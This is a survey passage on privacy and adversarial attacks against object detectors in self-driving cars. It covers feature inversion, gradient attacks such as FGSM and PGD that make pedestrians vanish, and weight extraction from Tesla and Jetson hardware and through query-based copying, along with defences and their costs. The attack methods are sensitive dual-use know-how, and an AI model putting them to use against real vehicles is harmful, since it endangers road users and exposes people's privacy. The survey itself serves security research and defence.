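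A simple inverse network produces blurry images where the features are ambiguous, because its output tends toward the average of all the images that fit. Newer attacks use image generators to sharpen the result. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called FIA-Flow, which needs at most 4,096 pairs. One module translates the features into the compressed code that an image generator works with. A second corrects this code in a single step, using flow matching, and a decoder turns it into a picture.

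Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction from a rough starting point to a finished image. If one value in the code starts at 0.2 and should end at 0.8, the network learns a velocity of 0.6, and the value passes 0.5 halfway. One step is enough because the translated features start close to the target.

Ren and colleagues measured how often a standard classifier recognised the correct class in the recovered image. It did so for 71.3% of images recovered from early-stage features of ResNet-50, which is itself a classifier, and for 36.8% of those recovered from last-stage features. For YOLO11n, the only detector they attacked, the figure was 23.6%, using features from deep in the backbone. With only 128 pairs instead of 4,096, the figure for the last stage of ResNet-50 was still 27.7%.

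*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) improved the starting point for recovering images. Its method predicts a range of images that would fit the features, including which neighbouring values are likely to vary together. It draws a starting point from this range and uses the features again at every step towards the finished image. On ConvNeXt, another classifier, the recovered image and the original had the same main object 74.5% of the time, as judged using a vision-language model, against 72.4% for FIA-Flow in the same comparison. The improvement is modest and took 68,410 training pairs.

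As with inversion from a detector's weights, the generator may have fabricated a sharp number plate in the picture. But Perera and colleagues' method produces a different picture on each draw, so an attacker could compare several and distrust details that change. Even details that stay the same could still reflect the generator's biases.

None of these three studies used driving scenes, and Perera and colleagues did not test any detectors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recovered camera images from shared bird's-eye-view features in *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, using simulated driving scenes from the OPV2V dataset. Their network labels areas of the road map instead of detecting objects. The recovered images could show the type and colour of nearby vehicles. It is still unclear how well an attacker could recover faces and licence plates from a detector's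 features in real traffic.

### What could leak, and to whom

Membership inference can only indicate whether an image the attacker already has was used to train the detector. A carmaker might use it to check whether a rival had trained on stolen recordings, and a pedestrian might use it to check whether a company had trained on a photograph without permission. It could also link a leaked recording of a test route to a particular manufacturer, but it wouldn't reveal a route the attacker didn't already know about.

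Feature inversion gives the attacker new pictures. The intended recipients of the features, such as the server's operator and the drivers or makers of other vehicles, are best placed to use it, but someone who intercepts the transmission could do the same. Faces and number plates in the pictures identify people, and shopfronts and street signs show where they were. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could track police cars without being nearby. Features from a prototype vehicle could also show where its manufacturer was testing it.

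Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception* that privacy concerns already discourage carmakers from sharing raw sensor data, even though sharing it improves accuracy. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes sharing features instead as the current compromise, which keeps most of the benefit but still needs explicit protection against reconstruction.

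### Protections and their costs

The main protection for training images is differentially private training. It limits how much any single image can change the finished model. Formally, if *D* and *D′* are training sets that differ in one image, then for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

where *A* is the training procedure and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. With *ε* = 0.1, adding an image can make any result at most about 10% more likely, apart from *δ*. In practice, the computer shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise before updating the weights.

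Park and Kang tried this on SSD. The accuracy of their attack fell from 71.1% to 50.5%, which is close to guessing, but the detector's mAP also fell from 74.3 to 67.3, a large loss for a detector that has to find pedestrians. They added so little noise that *ε* was about 387 million, which made the formal guarantee worthless. The training stopped their attack, but there is no proof that it would stop a better one. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, barely affected the attack.

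A less burdensome defence is to return only final boxes, without scores or duplicates, which withholds most of the information the canvas method uses. Biton and colleagues show that running time can still leak information. Hiding the running time would require making every image take as long as the slowest one, which they consider impractical for real-time systems. Detectors without non-maximum suppression avoid this timing leak.

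Random noise is a poor way to protect features because noise that hides faces from an attacker also hides pedestrians from the server. Azizian and Bajić instead insert a small network that learns to keep the information the detector needs while preventing an inverse network, trained alongside it, from reconstructing the image. Wang and colleagues use a similar network. Perera and colleagues tested their own attack against DISCO, a defence that blanks some of the features, and against heavy JPEG compression.

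| Protection | Network | Attack result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned filter (Azizian and Bajić) | YOLOv5m detector | Under 21% of faces and almost no plates recognised | Under 1 point of mAP |
| Hiding network (Wang and colleagues) | Road-map segmentation | Image similarity (PSNR) falls from 13.4 to 12.9 dB | 10% more running time |
| DISCO (Perera and colleagues) | ConvNeXt classifier | Segmentation score on recovered images falls from 65.9 to 60.2 | 2.0 points of accuracy |
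| JPEG compression (Perera and colleagues) | ConvNeXt classifier | Same score falls from 65.9 to 37.7 | 0.8 points of accuracy |

The evidence is best for the learned filter, because Azizian and Bajić trained a new inverse network against each finished version. Even so, the recogniser identified 21% of the faces, whereas guessing among 1,680 people would succeed about 0.06% of the time. The filter took about 4 milliseconds on a graphics processor, but the complete system was far too slow for driving, at more than two seconds per image, mostly for compression.

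The half-decibel reduction in image quality that Wang and colleagues call significant is small, and they describe no test against a freshly trained attacker. PSNR is also a weak measure of privacy. Azizian and Bajić show a noisy picture with a PSNR of 28.0 dB in which the face and plate are perfectly readable, and a cleaner one at 41.4 dB in which they are hidden. Ordinary compression also hid more than DISCO did and reduced accuracy less, though this was tested with one classifier on everyday photographs.

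Encrypting the transmission stops eavesdroppers, but a recipient who decrypts the features can still invert them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server compute on encrypted values without reading them. *Sarus* (2026) applies it to merging the perception results of several vehicles or suppliers. Computing on encrypted values is generally much slower, which matters when a car needs the result in time to brake. Vehicles could instead share only their final bounding boxes, which contain no image to reconstruct but omit evidence that might help another car detect a partly hidden pedestrian.

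### When the attacker owns the car

In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, slides published by the standards body GlobalPlatform, Wallace Ruiz recommends the usual defenses against model inversion and membership inference: limiting sensitive data, limiting the rate of queries and monitoring use. Rate limits and monitoring work for a model on a company's server, where the company can count requests and block a suspicious customer.

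Query limits and logging don't work against someone who has extracted the model from a car and runs it on a private computer. That person can make unlimited queries, and the manufacturer has no record of them. Park and Kang assume that the attacker can change the detector's thresholds, which seems generous for an online service but is realistic here. The attacker can also read the internal values that Mancera and colleagues used.

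Feature inversion may not require extraction. An owner who can record both the camera images and the features that the car sends out collects training pairs by driving. At one pair per second, 4,096 pairs take 68 minutes. If other cars of the same type use the same network, an inverse network trained on these pairs should work on their features too. A query limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the car from using the service.

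Limiting sensitive data still helps, because the manufacturer can do it before the car is sold. The manufacturer can blur faces and plates in the training images, discard recordings it doesn't need, and use privacy-preserving training if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. The car itself has to filter live images before it sends out any features.

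## How small changes to an image defeat a detector

DIODE turns random noise into an image in which a detector finds a chosen list of boxes. An adversarial attack applies the same kind of gradient to a real photograph, and it limits how far each pixel can move so that a person would notice little or nothing. Let *x* be the photograph, *y* the correct list of boxes, *f* the detector and *L* its training loss. The attacker looks for the change *d* that solves

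maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with |*d*(*i*)| ≤ *e* for every *i*,

where *i* runs over all the colour values in the image. The result is an adversarial perturbation, and *e* is the attacker's budget. A colour value is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets a value of 100 end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

This limit on the largest single change, called an L∞ limit, is the most common choice, according to Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. The main alternative, an L2 limit, applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels a lot by leaving others alone.

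### The one-step attack

For a very small change, the loss rises in proportion to its slopes. If *g*(*i*) is the slope of the loss for colour value *i*, then

*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) + Σ *g*(*i*) · *d*(*i*).

The attacker can make this sum as large as possible by dealing with each term separately. Wherever the slope is positive, the value should go up by the full *e*, and wherever it is negative, the value should go down by the full *e*:

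*d*(*i*) = *e* · sign(*g*(*i*)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) derives it as the exact solution to the linear version of the problem. The size of a pixel's slope doesn't affect how far the pixel moves, because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately.

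A simple linear detector shows how these tiny changes add up. Suppose it takes an image of 320 by 320 pixels, which has 307,200 colour values, and multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001. The sum of the products, plus a constant, is the object score *s*, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). On a clean image of a pedestrian, the score is 2.0, so the confidence is 0.88.

The attacker can change each colour value by at most two levels out of 255, or about 0.0078 on a scale of 0 to 1. They darken every value with a positive weight and brighten every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 × 0.0078, or about 0.0000078, but all 307,200 changes together lower it by 2.41. The score falls from 2.0 to −0.41 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.40. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the software discards the pedestrian detection.

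### Why random testing misses the worst case

Now suppose each value goes up or down by 2/255 at random. About half the changes lower the score and half raise it, so they almost cancel out. The typical shift in the score grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 554, so the shift is 554 × 0.0000078, or about 0.004, and the confidence stays at 0.88. The attacker's change has more than 500 times as great an effect, though it is no larger at any pixel.

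For random noise to hide the pedestrian, about 91.5% of the values would have to move in the harmful direction. The share that does so rarely differs from 50% by more than a few tenths of a percentage point, and the probability of it reaching 91.5% is below one in 10^45,000. A tester who tried a million noisy copies of the image would probably not see the confidence fall below 0.878 and might conclude that the detector was very stable.

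Resolution also widens the gap. With four times as many colour values and weights of the same size, the worst-case shift would be four times as large, but the typical random shift would only double. (A network trained on larger images might well have smaller weights, so this doesn't mean that sharper cameras are always easier to attack.)

Real detectors show the same contrast. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested two transformer-based detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs with a budget of 8/255. Random changes of this size lowered the mAP of DETR from 42.1 to 39.9 and that of DINO, a more recent design, from 56.8 to 56.2. Changes of the same size that followed the gradient lowered them to 0.97 and 1.44. Tests with noisy images can show how well a detector copes with a poor camera sensor, but they provide almost no evidence of how well it would withstand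 an attacker.

### Repeating the step

The linear approximation is accurate only for very small changes. In a deep network, the slope for one pixel depends on the values of the others and can shrink, grow or reverse as the image changes. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.5 per level for the first three levels and then lowers it by 0.5 per level. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM uses only the initial upward slope and brightens the pixel by all 8. The loss rises by 1.5 and then falls by 2.5, so the attack lowers the loss by 1.0 overall and improves the detector's prediction.

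Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one:

*x*(next) = Π[ *x*(now) + *a* · sign(*g*(now)) ].

Here *a* is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. In the example, steps of 2 levels take the pixel to 2 and then to 4, where the slope has reversed, so the next step takes it back to 2. It stays near the peak, with the loss 1.0 higher than at the start. The word "descent" comes from the usual form of the method, which minimises a loss.

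Published attacks on detectors often use about ten steps. Jayasundara and colleagues, for instance, took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so a pixel could reach its limit in four steps, leaving six that could reverse the change. They started from a random point within the budget, a common precaution against an unhelpful gradient at the original image.

PGD still relies on gradients, which can almost disappear in some parts of a network. In a transformer, attention controls how much information each part of the image draws from every other part. It calculates raw scores, then turns them into shares that add up to 1. When one share is close to 1, small changes to the raw scores barely affect any of the shares, and the gradient almost disappears. Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DETR's mAP to 7.96 with an attack designed to distort the shares, and to 0.97 when they targeted the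 raw scores with the same goal. The detector was equally vulnerable in both cases, but the first attack did less damage because it had a less useful gradient.

After the network scores the candidate boxes, a confidence threshold keeps or discards each one. The final list therefore changes in jumps, which give attackers no useful gradient. Attackers instead optimise the candidate scores before thresholding and non-maximum suppression (NMS), and expect the final list to change as a result.

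For these reasons, no gradient attack is certain to find the worst change. If PGD reduces a detector's mAP to 20, the true worst case within the budget is 20 or lower.

### Four ways to make a detector wrong

An attacker who just maximises the loss gets an unpredictable mixture of errors. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed how to choose the error by changing the list of boxes that the loss compares with the predictions.

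To make objects vanish, the attacker replaces the correct list of objects with an empty one and minimises the loss. The remaining part of the loss penalises each candidate box predicted to contain an object by −ln(1 − *C*), where *C* is the box's objectness. A box with objectness 0.9 contributes 2.30 and one with 0.4 contributes 0.51, so the optimisation concentrates on the most confident detections.

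To change an object's class, the attacker keeps the detector's own boxes but gives them wrong labels, and again minimises the loss. Chow and colleagues tried both the second most likely class and the least likely class as the wrong label. In one example, the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella.

They invented objects by keeping the detector's own list and maximising the loss, which filled the image with confident false boxes. PhantomSponges, a more selective attack that Winter and colleagues tested, adds false objects while trying to preserve the real ones. The changes need not look like the objects they create. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, found that the patterns producing false cars in a standard detector were mostly unstructured.

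The attacker can also shift the box without changing the detected object or its class. One way is to maximise only the part of the loss that measures position errors. Another, ShiftAttack, exploits NMS. According to Winter and colleagues, it raises the confidence of badly placed candidate boxes until they replace the well-placed ones.

Lébé and colleagues tested all four aims on KITTI's driving images, which contain cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They attacked two one-stage detectors, SSD and FCOS, within an L2 budget. The table gives the mAP of the standard versions at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

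| Aim of the attack | SSD, budget 1.0 | SSD, budget 3.0 | FCOS, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.8 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| Make objects vanish | 32.7 | 1.6 | 57.5 |
| Change their class | 34.8 | 13.4 | 66.7 |
| Invent objects | 21.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |
| Shift their boxes | 27.5 | 7.0 | 36.9 |

Which attack does the most damage depends on the detector and the size of the perturbation. Attacks that invented objects hurt SSD most at the smaller perturbation budget, and attacks that made objects vanish hurt it most at the larger one. FCOS was most sensitive to attacks that shifted its bounding boxes. A detector that resists one kind of attack may therefore do much worse against another.

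These budgets are very small. The images have 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million colour values. An L2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change about 65,000 of those values, or 2%, by one brightness level each, and a budget of 3.0 raises that to about 19%.

### Results on driving scenes and everyday photographs

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked FCOS3D and PGD, two detectors that estimate the 3D positions of objects from camera images. They call the second detector PGD-Det because one of the attacks is also named PGD. They used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each, filmed with six cameras covering every direction around the car. The limit on changes to the image was 5, presumably in brightness levels, and the PGD attack took ten steps.

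They also tried the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a different objective. The original version, for classifiers, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls until the score of the attacker's chosen class exceeds every other class's score by a set margin.

| Attack | FCOS3D's mAP | PGD-Det's mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| FGSM | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| PGD | 3.9 | 19.6 |
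| C&W | 2.6 | 2.7 |

As expected, the iterated attack did more damage to FCOS3D than the single step. PGD-Det's score of 19.6 under PGD is odd, because any change that FGSM can make is also within PGD's budget, and a well-tuned PGD attack should normally do at least as much damage. Li and colleagues found that more steps made the attack stronger, but PGD-Det still lost less accuracy than FCOS3D. Someone who had tried only PGD would have concluded that PGD-Det was much safer, because it kept 62% of its accuracy and FCOS3D kept 13%. Both kept only about 9% under C&W, so PGD-Det had seemed robust because the PGD attack failed.

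*Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that PGD did more damage than FGSM to a two-stage detector, which is the more usual pattern. The test images were high-resolution pictures of real driving scenes from the ApolloScape collection. PGD severely reduced the detector's accuracy and increased its false detections. FGSM had a more limited effect, though it also caused losses in critical categories.

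Detectors for everyday photographs are just as fragile. The table gives the mAP under some of the strongest attacks by researchers with full access to the detector.

| Detector and images | Attack | Largest change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | Vanishing | 8 levels | 83.4 | 0.3 | Chow and colleagues |
| SSD, Pascal VOC | Vanishing | 8 levels | 78.1 | 5.6 | Chow and colleagues |
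| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | OSFD, which distorts features | 7 levels | 75.8 | 6.6 | Winter and colleagues |
| DETR, COCO | Distorted attention | 8 levels | 42.1 | 1.0 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
| DINO, COCO | Distorted attention | 8 levels | 56.8 | 1.4 | Jayasundara and colleagues |

Size and accuracy on clean images offer little protection. The largest of the eight detectors that Jayasundara and colleagues attacked has more than a billion weights and had the highest score on clean photographs, 62.1. Their attack reduced that score to 11.6. The smaller detectors scored even lower under attack, but a detector scoring 11.6 would still miss most objects.

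Most of these attacks calculate a new change for every image. The vanishing attack took Chow and colleagues 0.37 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, while a camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 0.03 seconds. OSFD took Winter and colleagues 44 seconds per image. Faster hardware would shorten both times, but an attacker can also avoid this delay with a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many images. Chow and colleagues spent 8 hours preparing one, and adding it to an image then took about a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than changes calculated for each image, lowering YOLOv3's mAP to 14.2 instead of 0.3 and SSD's to 31.8 instead of 5.6.

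### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

The published numbers rarely allow detectors to be ranked by how well they survive an attack. Winter and colleagues reviewed dozens of attacks and called a comparison "almost impossible".

The budget *e* means different things in different attacks. In an attack called EBAD, it limits the total change to each colour value. In another, CAA, it limits only the change in each step, so the finished image can differ from the original by more than *e*. OSFD with a setting of 5 produced changes of up to 7 levels. L2 budgets are on a different scale because they limit the combined size of all the changes. An L2 budget of 1.0 allows far less total change than a budget of 8/255 (0.031) for each value. If an attacker changes every value in one of Lébé and colleagues' KITTI images by 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 56.

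Even a correctly measured L∞ budget is a poor guide to how visible a change is, because it limits only the largest change to any single value. In the linear example, changing all 307,200 values by 7 levels gives an L2 size of about 3,900 levels, and changing a tenth of them by 10 levels gives about 1,750, yet the second change has the larger L∞ size. Winter and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. They measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network finds in two images and agrees fairly well with human judgement. OSFD's changes of up to 7 levels had an LPIPS distance of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD's changes of up to 10 levels. L2 size tracked visibility better than L∞ size did.

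Researchers also count success differently. EBAD's success rate is the share of images in which the target object gets the attacker's chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. ASC, a vanishing attack, uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies with the detector. An 80% success rate in one paper could therefore correspond to a much lower or higher rate in another. mAP is more uniform but combines different kinds of error, so Winter and colleagues added one score for finding objects regardless of class and another for classifying them correctly. EBAD cut YOLOv3's first score by 19.5% and its second by 51.0%, so the detector still found most of the objects but mislabelled them. The distinction matters for safety because a car might still brake for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist but can't brake for one its detector misses.

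The reported strength of an attack can depend heavily on how the test software resizes images. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack designed for transformers, on DETR with changes of up to 30 levels. AFOG resizes each image before altering it. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3 to 13.2 on the altered images, but recovered to 66.6 when the researchers scaled those images back to their original size. Cars also resize and process camera images before detection, so the order of these steps could decide whether a digital attack works.

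The same attack can also give different results when different researchers test it. Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP on Pascal VOC to 0.3 in their own tests, but only to 17.2 in a later test by Winter and colleagues. Differences in the detector's weights, the attack's settings or the handling of the images could each explain the gap.

The success of an attack depends most on the attacker's access to the detector. In Winter and colleagues' tests, DINO seemed to be the most robust of seven detectors and lost at most 40% of its mAP, but they attacked it only with changes designed on other models. Jayasundara and colleagues calculated gradients through DINO itself and removed 97% of its mAP, so its apparent robustness depended on the attacker not having its weights. The two papers used different test images and IoU thresholds, but those differences could hardly explain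 such a large gap.

Winter and colleagues propose a common benchmark that tests every attack with the same detectors, images and scores. It solves several of these problems, but it has a serious gap for cars: it includes no attack designed mainly to make objects vanish, because they found no recent one with public code. They also ran most attacks at their default strength, so an attack may have scored poorly because it changed the image only slightly, not because the method is poor.

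### The assumption that the attacker can alter every pixel

All the attacks in this section assume that someone can change each colour value in the image separately, after the camera has recorded it and before the detector receives it. In a car, this would require control of the camera, its connection to the computer or the software that handles the frames. An attacker with that much control would often have simpler options, such as replaying an old recording of an empty road. The change also wouldn't need to be invisible, since nobody inspects the frames while the car is moving. An attacker outside the car can't feasibly change pixels one by one, as Li and colleagues point out, and has to use something like a printed patch or a projected light.

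The assumption is still useful for measuring how sensitive a detector is. It gives the attacker every advantage within a precisely defined limit, so the result doesn't depend on the weather, the printer or the camera angle. A laboratory can repeat the test on thousands of images without a test track. The test also gives an early warning, because a detector that loses nearly all its accuracy when each pixel changes by 3% of its range is relying on patterns that a person would not use to recognise a pedestrian, and other changes could disrupt those patterns too. Patch attacks use the same kind of optimisation with different limits on where and how the image can change.

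If engineers could prove that no change of up to 8 levels hides a pedestrian, the proof would also cover some natural hazards, such as sensor noise of up to 8 levels. An attack that fails to find a change that hides the pedestrian doesn't prove that none exists, as the results for PGD-Det show.

But tests that allow only a small change to each pixel don't cover a large change in one place. A sticker might alter only a few thousand pixels but change each by 200 levels, far more than a limit of 8 allows. A detector could pass every test of the kind described here and still miss a pedestrian carrying a bag printed with an adversarial pattern.

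## How an attacker obtains the model or a substitute

The most damaging attacks on a detector follow its gradient, and computing the exact gradient requires the weights, which manufacturers keep secret. An attacker can try to take the weights from a car's computer, or can collect the detector's outputs for many images and train a copy that behaves like it. Both are forms of model extraction. Instead of extracting the target model, the attacker can design the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning it also succeeds on a model it wasn't designed for.

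### Breaking into the car's computer

A car's owner can remove the computer that runs the detector and work on it for months. In December 2023, three researchers from TU Berlin reported that they had gained root access (full control of the operating system) to the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, by briefly disturbing the power supply of its main chip. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) identifies the computer as Hardware 3. According to the abstract of the researchers' talk, published by the hacker association CCC, the attack can extract arbitrary code and user data. The attack also yielded cryptographic keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers. The abstract doesn't say that the researchers extracted any of Autopilot's neural networks, which it mentions only as something the security protects from competitors.

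The team later attacked the next generation, Hardware 4. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report that Tesla encrypts the weights before sending them to the car, and that the decrypted weights never leave secure memory in the neural processor. But they also list the weights' encryption key among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with that key could presumably decrypt the weights on another machine, though the slides show no decrypted network.

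Root access to a car's computer doesn't by itself give an attacker the gradients of the networks running on it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on Tesla's older Hardware 2.5 by researchers who already had root access. They could feed their own images to the network that detects rain on the windscreen and read its score. But Tesla had converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled some layers in a private format, so the researchers treated it as a black box. They decided against estimating gradients or training a substitute because each query took at least a second. They used a search method that needs no gradients, and it raised the rain score of one image from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that were hard to see.

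### Measuring a chip while it computes

A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation depend slightly on the numbers it processes. A convolution adds up its products one after another, so an attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict the signal each input should produce, and compare the predictions with measurements.

Suppose the signal rises with the number of ones in a product's binary form, and the inputs are 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives the products 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three ones. If the measured signal stays level and then rises, the weight is more likely to be 3. Real signals are so noisy that the comparison takes hundreds of thousands or millions of measurements.

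*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use this approach to recover weights from graphics processors. Formally published in 2025, it covers two small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, with random weights instead of trained ones. Measuring the Jetson Nano took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. The researchers thought a full extraction was beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

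That judgement assumed that deeper layers would need no more measurements than the first. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, reports that the number grows exponentially with depth. Even in noise-free simulations, a working copy of an 8-layer classifier took 5,000 measurements and one of an 11-layer classifier took 20,000, while 200,000 were too few for a 21-layer classifier. One reason is that a trained network's values vary less in deeper layers, which leaves less to compare. Another is that adding a small product to a large running sum often gives the same rounded result for neighbouring weights, so their signals are identical.

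They also simulated noise at a level matched to BarraCUDA's results. With 12.24 million measurements of a trained EfficientNet-B0, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.7% of the second layer's. BarraCUDA did much better, partly because its network had random weights.

Qaiss and colleagues' findings may not apply to cars, because they studied 16-bit floating-point numbers and suggest that integer arithmetic could be easier to attack. But in BarraCUDA's 8-bit experiments, each step in the deeper layers combined four weights, so there were 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations to test instead of 256. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the specialised matrix units that larger networks use, again with a tiny test network.

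| Research | Device | What the researchers obtained | Driving networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Autopilot Hardware 2.5 | Root access and the ability to run the networks | Ran them, but without gradients |
| TU Berlin, 2023 | Autopilot Hardware 3 | Root access, code, user data and keys | None named |
| Kühnapfel and colleagues | Autopilot Hardware 4 | Root access and keys, with the weight encryption key listed as extractable | No decrypted network shown |
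| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | No |
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | No |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | Weights from a two-layer test network | No |

Recovering only some of a model's layers could still help an attacker. In simulations with small classifiers, Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers and retrained the rest. Adversarial examples designed using the resulting surrogate transferred to the target more often than those from a surrogate trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with the number of recovered layers.

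### Training a copy from the detector's answers

An attacker who can submit images to a detector and read the boxes it returns can use those boxes as labels to train another detector, without needing the original's weights. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MEAOD* with a limit of 10,000 queries and a target that returned boxes, classes and confidence scores. They trained one set of targets on nuImages, a driving dataset with ten classes, and drew most of their queries from BDD100k, another driving dataset.

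MEAOD spends 6,000 queries on images that confuse the current copy. For each detected object, it calculates

*U* = *C* · (1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂))²,

where *C* is the objectness and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest class probabilities. With an objectness of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.73. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, it is only 0.004, because the copy already knows the class. MEAOD multiplies this by a measure of how much the candidate boxes around the object disagree, adds up the products for each image, and submits the images with the highest totals. After each round it retrains the copy.

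| Target | Target's mAP@50 | Copy's design | Copy's mAP@50 | Share of target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | YOLOv5 | 0.579 | 81% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv7 | 0.554 | 70% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv5 | 0.576 | 73% |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.615 | YOLOv5 | 0.523 | 85% |

Hiding the detector's architecture would have protected it very little, since a YOLOv5 copy of the YOLOv7 target did slightly better than a YOLOv7 copy. The copy in the last row had the lowest score of the four, and it came closest to its target, at 85%, only because that target was weak. Training a copy took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 81 to 127 hours for the targets. In tests with up to 25,000 queries, the copies levelled off at about 86% of the target's score.

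Rare classes are difficult to copy because the attacker's images contain few examples of them. Li and colleagues give traffic cones and signs as examples, since ordinary street images mostly show vehicles and pedestrians. Adding arbitrary images doesn't help, because a detector usually returns no boxes for unfamiliar pictures. The target's mistakes also affect the copy. If the target misses a cone, that area is labeled as background, and the copy learns to ignore cones. MEAOD uses its remaining 4,000 queries on images of rare classes from the internet. In a test without corrections to the labels, these images raised the copy's score from 74% to 80% of the target's. An attacker interested only in pedestrians could skip this step.

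The experiments imitate a detector on a cloud server. In a car, the attacker would first need a way to insert images and read the boxes, which could require root access. The speed of the car's computer would matter less, since 10,000 queries would take under three hours even at the one second per query that discouraged Tencent's researchers.

A manufacturer could try to make copies of its detector recognisable. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) describes how an owner can build unusual behaviour into a detector as a watermark. That might help prove a theft in court, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the copy privately to design an attack.

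Li and colleagues measured how well the copies detect objects, but their main experiments did not use a copy to mount an adversarial attack. A copy's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well such an attack would work. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, credits Papernot and colleagues with first attacking a model through a stolen substitute. It adds that many later studies of this method measure only how well attacks transfer to the target, not how well the substitute performs the target's task.

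### Why attacks transfer

A surrogate can help an attacker even if it differs greatly from the target. The linear detector in the earlier example has 307,200 weights of +0.001 or −0.001 and gives a pedestrian a score of 2.0. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower that score by 9.64 with a budget of 8/255 per value. If the attacker uses a surrogate's signs instead, and a share *p* of them are right, the score falls by 9.64 × (2*p* − 1), because each wrong sign cancels a right one. At 50% agreement, the attack has no effect on the score. At just over 60%, the score falls to zero and the confidence to 0.5, which is low enough to hide a pedestrian at a common threshold.

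Random guessing would almost never get 60% of so many signs right, but two networks trained for the same task don't differ at random. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists explanations in which models learn similar features, weights or decision boundaries, which are the lines between one answer and another. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports a study that found the boundaries of two models were, on average, closer to each other than to the inputs. A change large enough to cross one boundary therefore needs to be only a little larger to cross both.

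The same reasoning applies to small changes in a deep network. If *g* is the target's gradient and *h* the surrogate's, a step of length *e* along *h* raises the target's loss by about

*e* · ‖*g*‖ · cos(*g*, *h*),

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the target's gradient and the cosine measures how well the two gradients align. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use both quantities to explain transfer, together with the variability of the surrogate's loss. An overly complex surrogate has a more erratic loss, so an attack can end up exploiting peculiarities that the target doesn't share.

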